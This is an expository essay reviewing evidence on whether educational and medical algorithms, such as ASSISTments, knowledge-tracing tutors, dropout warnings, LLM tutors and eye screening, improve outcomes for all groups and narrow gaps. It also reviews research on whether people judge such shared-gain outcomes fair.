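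In a 2024 study of a larger rollout, Jane Huang and colleagues followed more than 17,000 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins Medicine, where some primary care clinics had started to use autonomous screening and others had not. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients who got their annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics with the system than at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with the system and fell slightly at the others. The gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5.

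These figures suggest that the rate for Asian patients hardly changed, because the gap shrank by almost exactly as much as the rate for Black patients rose. This is closer to levelling up than to a rising tide. The clinics also weren't chosen at random, and the period includes the pandemic, so something else about those clinics may explain part of the difference. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but only a randomised trial could rule out that explanation.

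The software can produce these gains without predicting better than an eye specialist, as long as it is good enough and available when the patient is there. Black patients had been missing the most tests, so making tests easier to get could help them most. As with the landlord's deposit, the old arrangement had hurt the disadvantaged group more.

Photographing one patient also takes almost nothing away from other patients, whereas giving one patient a place in the hospital's care program leaves one fewer for everyone else. Patients may still compete for the next step, an appointment with a specialist, because specialists have limited time. In Wolf and colleagues' trial, 64% of the patients with an abnormal result from the software went on to see a specialist. If appointments are scarce, a clinic that finds more disease in both groups still has to decide which patients wait.

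## Have educational algorithms raised all students and narrowed gaps?

Real schools and universities have used software to teach, advise and flag students for decades. Relatively few evaluations report how much each group gained. Those that do have found that gaps narrowed in some cases and widened in others, sometimes with the same program.

### Who finished the free online courses

Hansen and Reich drew their figures from 68 free online courses that Harvard and MIT offered between 2012 and 2014. More than a million people took part. The study covers 164,198 participants in the United States, aged 13 to 69, whose addresses the researchers could match to a neighbourhood of about 1,500 people.

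On average, these participants lived in neighbourhoods with a median household income of $69,641, compared with $57,643 nationally. Among participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was $23,181, almost twice as large. Each additional $20,000 of neighbourhood income was associated with 27% higher odds of taking part.

Among people who had enrolled, background usually mattered less. Across all ages, the odds of earning a certificate were only 6% higher for each extra $30,500 of neighbourhood income. Teenagers were the exception. Those with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of similar teenagers in the same course without a college-educated parent. For example, if 5% of the teenagers without one earned a certificate, about 8.4% of those with one would.

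This fits a widening gap, since better-off students were more likely both to start a course and to finish it. But it can't show one, because the study is observational and measures certificates rather than learning. Nobody tested what the students knew before and after, or what they would have learned without the courses. A group's average gain also depends on how much each user benefits:

average gain = share who use the course × gain per user

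Suppose 10% of advantaged students use a course and gain 4 marks each, while 5% of disadvantaged students use it and gain 12 marks each because they had no other good teaching. The average gains across each whole group are 0.4 and 0.6 marks, so the gap narrows even though advantaged students are twice as likely to use the course. The television program *Sesame Street*, which Hansen and Reich mention, may be a real example. Early research found that advantaged children watched more of it and learned at least as much from it, but later research found that it had narrowed a gap in school readiness.

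Kizilcec and Lee write that most studies of educational technology fit the widening-gap pattern. The four studies they cite as evidence date from 1998 to 2013, before most schools used adaptive software. One of them found that home computers did more for the schoolwork of children from affluent families. They also list exceptions, including a trial of a homework program called ASSISTments.

### A homework program in Maine

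ASSISTments is a free website for mathematics homework. Students see immediately whether an answer is right, and some problems come with hints. The next morning, the teacher sees a grid of every student's answers, with the hardest problems and the most common mistakes marked. Some exercises continue until the student answers, say, three problems in a row correctly. The program relies on simple rules like this one more than on prediction, and the teacher chooses the homework.

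Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, tested an online mathematics homework program in a randomised trial with 2,850 seventh graders at 43 schools in Maine. Teachers in the treatment schools received training and coaching, and used the program for a year before the researchers measured its effect on a new class. The other schools kept their usual homework.

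Students in the treatment schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on a national test at the end of the year. The table groups these students by whether they scored above the median in mathematics the year before.

| Earlier score | Usual homework | ASSISTments | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the median | 650.9 | 665.3 | 14.4 points | 0.29 standard deviations |
| Above the median | 712.0 | 717.8 | 5.8 points | 0.12 standard deviations |

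In a randomised trial, students with low scores and students with high scores both gained from ASSISTments, and the gap between them was 52.5 points, compared with 61 with the usual homework. A difference this large between the two groups' gains would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.015). The trial does not show whether a gap between rich and poor students also narrowed.

Roschelle and colleagues suggest that strong students may already do well on homework without help. They also note that schools often prefer programs they can offer to everyone, partly out of concern for fairness.

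### The same program elsewhere

Maine had been giving every middle school student a laptop for years, and 93% of the students in the Maine trial were white. It was still unclear whether the program would work where fewer students had computers, according to The Hechinger Report's *The value of one-size-fits-all math homework*. The US Department of Education paid for a second trial in North Carolina, with 63 schools and a more varied population.

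The pandemic closed the schools in March 2020 and the state cancelled that year's tests, so the researchers had to wait until the students finished eighth grade. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*, report that students from the treatment schools still scored 0.10 standard deviations higher a year after the program ended. According to Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*, 21.5% of students from the treatment schools reached proficiency, compared with 15.8% of students from the other schools.

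Students who were not white started with lower scores and gained more than white students (p = 0.003). Hispanic students also gained more than non-Hispanic students. The early paper reports 0.14 standard deviations for the comparison by race. White students made up 56% of the trial's students, so if this figure is the difference between the two groups' gains, white students gained only about 0.04 standard deviations and the others gained about 0.18.

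Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for the trial, reports suggestive evidence in its *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024) that students with earlier scores above the median gained more, the opposite of the Maine result. The same trial therefore points to a narrowing gap by race and, less certainly, a widening gap by earlier score.

Both findings can be true. Suppose 60 of 100 white students and 40 of 100 other students had high earlier scores. Among high scorers, white students gain 1 point and the others gain 2. Among low scorers, white students gain 0 and the others gain 1. White students then gain 0.6 points on average and the others gain 1.4, which narrows the racial gap. But high scorers gain 1.4 points on average and low scorers gain 0.6, which widens the gap between them. A claim that a program closes "the achievement gap" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies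 the groups.

Nobody knows why high scorers did better in North Carolina and low scorers did better in Maine. One possibility is that high scorers in the two states were at different levels. Fewer than one in six students in the North Carolina comparison group were proficient by the end of eighth grade, so many students above the median still had a lot to learn. Another possibility is that the closures left students to work alone. Only 43% of the treatment teachers kept using the program remotely, and strong students may find it easier to learn without a teacher.

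A third evaluation, *Scaling Teachers' Professional Development for ASSISTments* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025), followed 2,855 students across the country between 2022 and 2024. It was planned as a randomised trial but ended up comparing these students with similar students elsewhere who had taken the same test. The overall difference was only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Students who had started below the median scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than their matches. They made up 57% of the sample, so the two figures imply that students above the median gained roughly nothing. If that is right, the program narrowed the gap in these classrooms by raising lower-scoring students, but it did not raise all students.

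### When tutoring software moves on too soon

More adaptive systems decide for each student how much practice is enough. Many use a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which keeps an estimate p of the probability that a student knows a skill. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

where s is the chance that a student who knows the skill slips, and g the chance that one who doesn't guesses correctly. The system then adds the chance T that the student learned the skill from this problem:

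p″ = p′ + (1 − p′)T

Once the estimate passes 0.95, the student moves on to the next skill.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated students who learn at different speeds. Slow learners have a 5% chance of learning the skill from each problem, so they need 20 problems on average. Fast learners have a 30% chance and need about three. One model fitted to both groups puts this chance, T, at about 10%. If the estimate p is 0.5 and both s and g are 0.2, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.80, and the shared T then raises it to 0.82. It should be 0.81 for a slow learner and 0.86 for a fast one. The system gives slow learners slightly too much credit after each problem, so it moves some of them on before they have learned the skill.

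| When the student moves on | Slow learners who never learn the skill | Fast learners who never learn it | Unneeded problems, slow and fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model reaches 95% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 and 5.1 |
| Accurate model for each group reaches 95% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 and 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 and 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 and 9.8 |

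The shared model is still much fairer than giving everyone the same practice. With identical practice, the average student would have to do about 46 more problems than necessary to get the gap down to 5 points.

Giving each group its own accurate model narrows the gap because fewer slow learners and more fast learners miss the skill. The fast learners lose the extra practice that the shared model had been giving them. Requiring five correct answers instead of three helps both groups and nearly removes the gap, but each student does about five more unneeded problems.

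Separate models don't help if the theory of learning behind them is wrong. Knowledge tracing assumes a student either has a skill or lacks it, but in a second simulation students improved gradually. The shared model moved slow learners on when they could answer 49% of problems correctly and fast learners when they could answer 60%. With separate models, these figures fell to 45% and 56%, so both groups were worse off and the gap was unchanged.

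Doroudi and Brunskill count an outcome as equitable if both groups reach the same level, however long it takes. In a class with fixed hours, a student who needs 20 problems per skill will learn fewer skills than one who needs three, even if the software judges both perfectly. The simulations involve no real students, so they show how a gap can arise but not how large it is in schools. But the researchers who introduced knowledge tracing saw the same pattern in their own classes. Weaker students got more practice than others but still less than they needed, and did worse on the test than the model had predicted.

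### Warnings without a plan

Dropout warning systems are used more for prediction than for teaching. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a risk score for every student in the middle grades, based on more than 40 facts about each one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help students then received.

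*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of the state's data. The scores ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate the effect of a warning, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the line between risk categories, who were nearly identical except for the label. The labels may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they had no effect.

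They also asked whether schools needed individual scores. At-risk students were concentrated in certain schools and districts, so the state could have directed help almost as well by choosing schools instead of individual students. The problem in Wisconsin was therefore that the scores did not lead to any particular help, and more accurate predictions would not have changed that.

Early warning systems can help students when schools have a procedure for using the warnings. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites an experiment by Faria and colleagues (2017) in 73 American high schools, where these systems reduced chronic absence and course failure. In the treatment schools, a team met regularly to review the warnings, choose a response for each student and check whether it had worked. After a year, 10% of students in the treatment schools were chronically absent, compared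 with 14% in the other schools, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. These are averages for all students, so they don't show whether any gap between groups changed.

### Georgia State and the advising trial

Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta, is a well-known success story. Since 2012, its software has checked every student's record daily for about 800 warning signs, such as a poor grade in a course that matters for the student's major. When it finds one, an adviser contacts the student. The university's graduation rate rose from 32% in 2003 to over 50%, and Georgia State reports that Black, Hispanic and low-income students now graduate at or above the rate for the whole student body.

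If the software caused this, it would be an extraordinary case of a closing gap, but the evidence only compares earlier years with later ones. Graduation rates had already been rising for nine years when the university adopted the system. The university also hired dozens of advisers, gave small grants to students about to drop out over unpaid bills, and redesigned courses. Each of these changes could have helped disadvantaged students most, even without the predictions.

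A randomised trial called MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success) tested part of the approach at 11 universities, including Georgia State. About 10,000 students from low-income families, or whose parents had not finished college, were eligible. Half of them got intensive advising from advisers who tracked their data and contacted them first. After four years, the research organisation Ithaka S+R found no clear effect across the 11 universities combined, but at Georgia State, students with the extra advising earned more credits and better grades.

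At Georgia State, students in the trial's comparison group still had the university's ordinary advising, which already used predictions. The trial therefore measured what more intensive advising added, and it doesn't show that the software is useless. It does suggest that other universities can't expect to match Georgia State's results by buying similar software. The trial also can't show whether the gap between participants and other students closed, because every participant was disadvantaged in some way.

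### Tutors that use language models

Trials since 2024 have tested tutoring systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these systems talk to students directly, while others advise a human tutor.

Tutor CoPilot is of the second kind. When a student makes a mistake in an online session, the tutor can press a button to get suggestions for a hint, a question or a simpler problem. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave it to some of 900 tutors, who worked with 1,800 students from underserved communities. Students whose tutors had the assistant passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for other students. Students of low-rated tutors gained the most. Their pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, close to the average for everybody else.

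This closes a gap between students with better and worse tutors. The poorest schools often have the least experienced staff, so a tool like this could also narrow gaps between schools, but the trial included no affluent students for comparison. A test taken minutes after a lesson is also weak evidence of what students will remember months later.

De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a chatbot in Nigerian secondary schools. Students used it to practise English after school for six weeks, with a teacher in the room. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students who weren't in the program. Students at all starting levels gained, but those with higher earlier scores gained most, which widened the gap between stronger and weaker students. Girls had started behind boys and gained more than they did, so the gender gap narrowed.

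Gains during practice can also disappear. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on practice problems by 48%, but when students took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than those who had practiced without a chatbot. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127% but had little effect on exam results. A school that measured only practice would have reported a large gain for everyone. All these trials used models that are now outdated, but a better model doesn't stop students from copying answers.

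### Access and use

Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, explain how educational AI systems can widen or narrow gaps. They examine the whole setting in which people use a system, the data behind it, its algorithms, and how people respond to its output. A problem in any of these can make a useful program help students who were already ahead more than it helps others.

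Educational algorithms can only help students who have access to them. In a 2015 survey, 5% of US families with children had no computer and 15% had no internet subscription. Having a device isn't enough. In another survey, 52% of children with a desktop or laptop at home often went online to learn about things that interested them, compared with 35% of those with only a phone or tablet. Language matters too. A program that gives hints only in English helps native speakers more, and one experiment found that African American students reasoned more scientifically with a virtual tutor that spoke African American English.

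Even when students have equal access, their gains depend on how much they use the program. In Maine, students used ASSISTments for required homework and averaged 14 hours over the year, less than the 18 to 24 that researchers had expected. When use is voluntary, motivated students and those who have done well before tend to use a program more. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt pointed out that studies of online mathematics programs often find gains for the roughly 5% of students who use them as much as the developers recommend. These students tend to be better off and already doing well.

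Chatbot use doesn't fully fit this pattern. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey found that 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers in the United States had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22% of white teenagers. But the Turkish experiment shows that more use doesn't always mean more learning. High-poverty districts were also less likely to have trained teachers to use AI (39%, compared with 67% of low-poverty districts), according to RAND's autumn 2024 survey of US school districts.

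Colleges can sometimes keep students from giving up. Holstein and Doroudi describe an experiment in which short exercises about belonging and personal values, given at the start of online courses, helped students from less developed countries persist. The exercises could eliminate the gap in completion between these students and those from richer countries.

### What teachers do with the information

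In the national evaluation of ASSISTments, teachers in 92% of classes opened the reports for at least half of the assignments, but students in these classes did not do significantly better than the comparison students. Students did score higher where teachers said they used the data to decide which homework problems to review with the class, but not where teachers used it to adjust their lessons in other ways. This is only a correlation, since better teachers may simply review homework better, but it fits the idea that information helps only if it changes something students experience.

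How teachers divide their attention can also affect which students gain. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2018), in *Student Learning Benefits of a Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool in AI-Enhanced Classrooms*, gave teachers smart glasses that showed which students were stuck or misusing the tutoring software. In an experiment with 286 students, the glasses led teachers to spend more time with students who had started with less knowledge. Students learned more overall, and the gap between those with less and more prior knowledge narrowed. A display that confirms a teacher's low opinion of some students could have the opposite effect. If the software then learns from the teacher's decisions, the teacher and the software can reinforce each other's mistakes.

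The effect also depends on how much room students have to improve. Strong students have little to gain from help with homework they already get right, but a self-paced program lets them move far ahead, so one student may be on chapter 25 while a classmate is on chapter 3.

Holstein and Doroudi propose that developers design systems to improve results for whole classes and districts as well as for individuals, and to narrow the gaps within those groups. They expect the objection that schools should not hold advanced students back to keep a gap from growing, and agree that narrowing gaps is not education's only goal. One way to reduce the conflict is to keep the class on roughly the same topic and give fast students harder problems on it, or have them help others. Advanced students would still learn more, but by studying the same topic in greater depth. They would reach later chapters more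 slowly, so the design would still hold them back somewhat.

Another worry is that software can reduce the pressure to fix the problem that made it necessary. A program that teaches children during a long teachers' strike clearly helps them. But if a district responds to such programs by cutting teachers in its poorest schools, the children there could be worse off than they would be with a teacher, even if they learn more than they would with no lessons.

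### Could the trials have detected a difference?

A trial can be large enough to show that a program works but too small to show which group of students gained more. Suppose a trial assigns individual students at random, and its estimate of the average gain has a standard error (typical error from chance) of s. If the students fall into two equal groups, the estimated gain for each group has a standard error of about 1.4s, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 2s. Detecting a difference as large as the overall gain therefore takes four times as many students as detecting the gain itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

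Trials that assign whole schools measure the difference between two groups' gains more precisely when both groups attend the same schools. A good principal or a bad flu season affects strong and weak students alike, so much of that noise cancels in the comparison. In Maine, the standard error was about 3.0 points for the overall gain and 3.5 for the difference between low and high scorers. Even so, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For Maine that is about 10 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, and the observed difference was 8.5. Finding a statistically significant difference therefore took luck, and results that barely reach significance tend to exaggerate the true difference.

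This cancelling doesn't help with differences between schools. Feng, Huang and Collins, in *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning*, report larger benefits in North Carolina schools with more economically disadvantaged students or fewer white students. The sample size for that comparison is 63 schools, regardless of how many students they have.

When researchers test many groups, one may appear to differ by chance. The North Carolina researchers compared students by race, Hispanic origin, earlier score, economic status, gender and disability. With six tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.008 instead of the usual 0.05. The difference by race meets this threshold, at 0.003, but the difference for Hispanic students, at 0.014, does not. The researchers found no evidence of a difference by economic status, which is the gap that Reich's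 diagrams are about, though a small difference could still exist.

In the national evaluation, the gain was statistically significant for students below the median but not for the whole sample. This doesn't show that low scorers gained more than high scorers. The implied difference between the two groups is about 1.2 points on the test. The standard error for low scorers was about half a point. If it was about the same for high scorers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

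## Do people judge such an algorithm fair?

Even a college that knew exactly how much each group had gained would need students and staff to accept its system. Kizilcec and Lee rank a closing gap above a widening one, and a widening gap above no gain for the disadvantaged group, because they expect "most observers" to agree. Researchers can test that expectation. In experiments, people judging from outside usually welcome gains for everyone, but members of an advantaged group often don't recognise that they will gain.

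### Do people want everyone to gain?

The economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel to compare policies for an imaginary country. In some questions, a policy raised one person's income and changed nobody else's. Only 54% of the answers fitted the principle that such a policy makes the community better off. According to *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a survey of such studies, students mostly rejected the principle when the extra income went to somebody near the top. They may have thought that poor people suffer from falling further behind.

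If so, the students weren't rejecting Pareto improvements. *Monotonicity and the Pareto Principle* (Amiel and Cowell, 1993) shows that raising an income is the same as making someone better off without harming others only if people are indifferent to how incomes are distributed. The question also resembles a case where the result is 80% for group A and 40% for group B, and only group A gains.

People accept shared gains more readily in experiments with real money. Beckman and colleagues had groups of five vote on changes that gave some members more and nobody less. Voters rejected these changes in about 10% of cases when they didn't know which place in the group they would get. When they knew their place, the rejection rate ranged from 6.8% in the United States to 28% in China.

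Traub and colleagues asked students in Hannover to rank 12 sets of incomes. Some students ranked them as outside decision makers, with no money of their own at stake. Here are five of the sets, with the average score those students gave them (a higher score is better).

| Incomes of the five people | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5.30 |
| 25, 27.5, 30, 32.5, 35 | 5.88 |
| 35, 35, 50, 55, 60 | 8.65 |
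| 35, 35, 35, 45, 90 | 8.80 |
| 0, 30, 40, 125, 125 | 4.02 |

Moving from the second row to the third makes everybody richer and widens the gap between the top and bottom incomes from 10 to 25. The students clearly preferred the third row, and they also preferred it to equal incomes of 30. This supports Kizilcec and Lee's view that a widening gap is better than no gain. The students even scored the fourth row slightly higher than the third, although its gap is more than twice as large and its average income is only 48, compared with 47. They seem to have cared more about the lowest incomes than about the gap, since they gave a low score to the last row, which has the highest average but leaves one person with nothing. However, they were ranking the incomes by preference, which may not match what they thought fair.

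### Fifty more bonuses for one team, five for the other

Group A's students would have a personal stake in the algorithm they were judging. *If you rise, I fall* (Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo, 2022) reports nine studies that tested whether Americans in advantaged groups can tell when a policy does them no harm.

In the first study, 594 white participants read about inequalities such as the one in mortgage lending, where white homebuyers had received $386.4 billion in a year and Latino homebuyers $12.6 billion. Some participants read that banks would lend Latino buyers another $7.3 billion and leave the total for white buyers unchanged. They rated the effect on white buyers' chances of getting a loan, from −3 (greatly harm) to 3 (greatly improve). The correct answer was 0, but the average across the inequalities was −0.50. Participants who read about cuts for the disadvantaged group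 gave an average rating of +0.47, as if those cuts would help their own group.

The seventh study comes closest to the case of a closing gap. The researchers gave 496 people a fake personality test and told them all that they belonged to a team called the Rattlers. In previous weeks, the Rattlers had received more bonuses than a rival team, the Eagles. Each participant then considered one of two plans for the coming week.

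| | Rattlers' bonuses | Eagles' bonuses | Gap | Expected effect on Rattlers | Voted for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous weeks | 126 | 79 | 47 | – | – |
| Both teams gain | 131 | 129 | 2 | −1.00 | 46% |
| Both teams lose | 121 | 29 | 92 | +0.71 | 42% |

On average, the Rattlers expected the first plan to harm their chances of a bonus and the second to improve them, but the opposite was true. The two averages differ by about one standard deviation, a large effect for a psychology experiment. The researchers had truthfully said that the votes would decide how many bonuses they paid. Even so, 54% voted against a plan that would have raised their own chances, and the two plans received about equal support. The more harm participants expected from a plan, the less they supported it.

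The experiment has several limits. Nobody asked the Rattlers whether the plans were fair. The plans differed both in whether people gained and in whether the gap narrowed, and no plan gave both teams equal gains, so we can't tell how much the narrowing gap mattered. The wording may also have contributed to the result, because the researchers offered the Rattlers "only 5 more bonuses".

The eighth study gives some reason to suspect the wording. There, 66% of the Rattlers who saw a single plan voted for it, although it gave the Eagles 50 more bonuses and the Rattlers none. They also expected less harm (an average of −0.36). It would be odd if people preferred gaining nothing to gaining five bonuses. Another possible explanation is that the researchers told participants in the eighth study that the winners were chosen at random, so the Rattlers had less reason to think they had earned their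 lead. The comparison is only suggestive because these were separate experiments.

Participants could also have taken "chances" to mean their chances relative to the other group. To check this, Brown and colleagues asked white participants in another study to compare their group's chances with its own past chances. The average was still −0.35, so this misunderstanding can't explain the whole effect. In a further study, participants read that more lending to Latino buyers would eventually increase lending to buyers of every race, and the average was −0.33. When the researchers said that anyone who wanted a loan could get one, the average was −0.12, which is still below zero but a small error on a seven-point scale.

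Most of the participants were politically liberal, and the error remained when the researchers took political views into account. The researchers did not study how disadvantaged groups see such policies, but they cite earlier work on university diversity policies. In that work, white Americans thought the policies would hurt them even when the policies benefited everyone, while Black Americans recognised the shared benefit.

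The size of the existing gap may affect this kind of thinking. Davidai (2023) found that the larger people think the gap between rich and poor is, the more they see success as zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain is always another's loss. If students think the same way, colleges with large gaps would have the most trouble persuading group A that both groups can gain.

Showing people the alternatives may increase support for levelling up. Some participants in the eighth study saw the plan with 50 more bonuses for the Eagles next to one that took 50 from the Rattlers, and 87% of them voted for levelling up. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 66%, because these voters couldn't choose to leave things as they were. But their average support for levelling up was also higher, at 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.56. The comparison hardly changed their mistaken expectation of harm.

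### Equal but worse

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,068 people in the UK about inequality in life satisfaction. The median answer was close to adding up the square roots of everyone's satisfaction, the method the priority score uses for the college's pass rates. Under this formula, a small gain for someone at 4 on a ten-point scale counts about 1.4 times as much as the same gain for someone at 8. The formula gives every gain a positive value, so it can't describe people who would rather the better-off gained nothing.

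Some people favor levelling down when the subject is health, choosing as if an extra year of life for the most privileged made society worse off. Researchers often study such preferences by asking people to choose between gains that are larger for a privileged group than for a deprived one, and small but equal gains for both. In *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality*, Comerford and colleagues (2023) gave 495 people in the United States and Britain either an abstract choice of this kind or one about rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic. The preference for levelling down was weaker in the pandemic version, so abstract surveys may exaggerate how much health people would give up for equality.

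Answers also change when people have time to think. In one kind of study, researchers use a number ε to describe how strongly people object to differences in health between rich and poor, and weight each person's health gain by

1 / H^ε

where H is the person's current level of health. One study estimated ε at 29. At that value, a small gain for someone with 60 years of healthy life counts about 87 times as much as the same gain for someone with 70. After other researchers explained the consequences of such answers and showed participants a video with arguments on both sides, they got a value of around 10, which makes the gain count about five times as much. Theirs was a small study, but a first answer to a survey may clearly not be a considered one.

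The baseline also matters. In a Finnish survey, most people rejected a tax on high earners to help low earners, even in a version where about half the money would have reached the poor. But when asked in the same survey about two possible outcomes of wage negotiations, people strongly preferred the more equal one, although its average pay was lower. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest people may favour whichever arrangement looks like the starting point, or may judge taxes and wages by different standards. A college could get different answers about the same pass rates depending on whether it presented them as changes since last year or as a choice between two new programs.

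### What people think of algorithms

Most studies of algorithms examine which parity measure people consider fairest, and the answer varies with the decision. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that for loans, people tended to prefer calibrated fairness, which takes account of how likely each applicant is to repay. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) tested two other scenarios and found that demographic parity, or equal decision rates, came closest to people's judgements. Other researchers found that people preferred equal false alarm rates in bail decisions, and equal rates of both kinds of error in predicting child maltreatment.

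These preferences are about decisions and errors, so they don't show what people think of shared gains. They may also depend on how researchers present the figures. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) warns that even college-educated people can't be expected to mentally calculate percentages for whole groups.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked about a choice between accuracy and equality. Their 85 participants, most of whom had some technical training, rated systems for detecting cancer. In one example, a model trained only on patients of Race A is 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three systems that could serve both groups:

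| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

Across questions with a ten-point gap like this one, participants gave the highest average fairness rating to the system that preserved the gap. They rated it clearly fairer than equality at the average, which would make cancer detection worse for Race A. They also tended to rate it above equality at the higher level, even though that would help Race B and harm nobody, but the evidence for this was weaker. When they did not know how accurate the separate models were, they preferred equality at the higher level.

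Tong and colleagues think that participants used the separate models as a baseline and saw the gap as a sign that cancer was harder to detect in one group. Participants had less reason to think so when the group with the better results also had far more training data, and in those cases the ratings of the three systems didn't differ significantly. Few people would probably call it unfair to detect more cancers in Race B without making results worse for Race A. Participants may have doubted that a system could do so, since the question didn't explain how. Only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the researchers' checks, which is another reason for caution.

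People's politics and race also affect their judgments. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, 1,193 Americans judged systems for hiring or bail. Whatever their politics or race, they liked systems that treated similar people alike and disliked ones that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about systems that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals trusted and supported such systems more than conservatives did. For bail, non-white participants considered them fairer than white participants did. Telling participants about past injustice made no significant difference.

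For hiring, participants rated systems that favoured marginalised groups above those that favoured privileged ones, but for bail they rated the two equally badly. Releasing one defendant doesn't require jailing another, so if people objected to these systems only because someone else would lose a place, they should have minded them less for bail. Many people apparently object to unequal treatment even when nobody loses by it. They might therefore accept a tutoring system that used the same rule for everyone and happened to help group B most, but reject one that gave group B priority, even if the pass rates were identical.

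*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found no significant difference between white participants' fairness ratings and those of other participants in a bail scenario, but more conservative participants gave higher ratings.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people judge an algorithm fair when it improves outcomes for both groups but narrows the gap by helping the disadvantaged group most. For a project called Unfair Fairness, a team at the Oxford Internet Institute has built online games about levelling down and invites players to answer surveys afterwards. The project's *Our Principles* explains the purpose of the surveys, but its website gives no results.

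A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could assign each participant to group A, group B or neither. They could show everyone pass rates of 60% and 40%, then a randomly chosen result from the running example, such as 80% and 65% or 80% and 50%. Participants would rate how fair the result was and, separately, whether it had harmed group A. The two ratings would show whether people who call a closing gap unfair understand that both groups gained.

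### What public opinion can settle

A college can use surveys to learn whether students are likely to accept a system, which matters because students may refuse to use one they consider unfair. Schokkaert and Tarroux make a similar point about democracies, where a government can hardly put a theory of justice into practice without enough public support. They add that surveys can also correct the intuitions of philosophers and economists, which may reflect their comfortable position. If nearly everyone outside a profession rejects one of its principles, its members have a reason to reexamine it.

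But a majority can be wrong about fairness, as many have been about slavery or women's rights. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises researchers who present their surveys as purely descriptive but treat people's judgements as a "ground truth" for choosing between fairness measures. The Unfair Fairness team also warns against justifying a moral or policy decision by survey data alone.

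Surveys are more useful for finding out why people disagree. Almås and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, describe people who accept income differences that reflect merit but object to those that reflect luck. Two people who share this principle can disagree about an actual gap because they believe it has different causes. In the 1990s, surveys found that East Germans wanted more redistribution than West Germans. Both groups wanted about the same level of inequality, but East Germans believed the existing level was higher.

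If group A's students voted against the college's system because they expected their own pass rate to fall, the college could show them that it had risen from 60% to 80%. If they understood the figures but objected that the system gave group B priority, they would be raising a moral question, and counting how many students agreed with them would not settle it.
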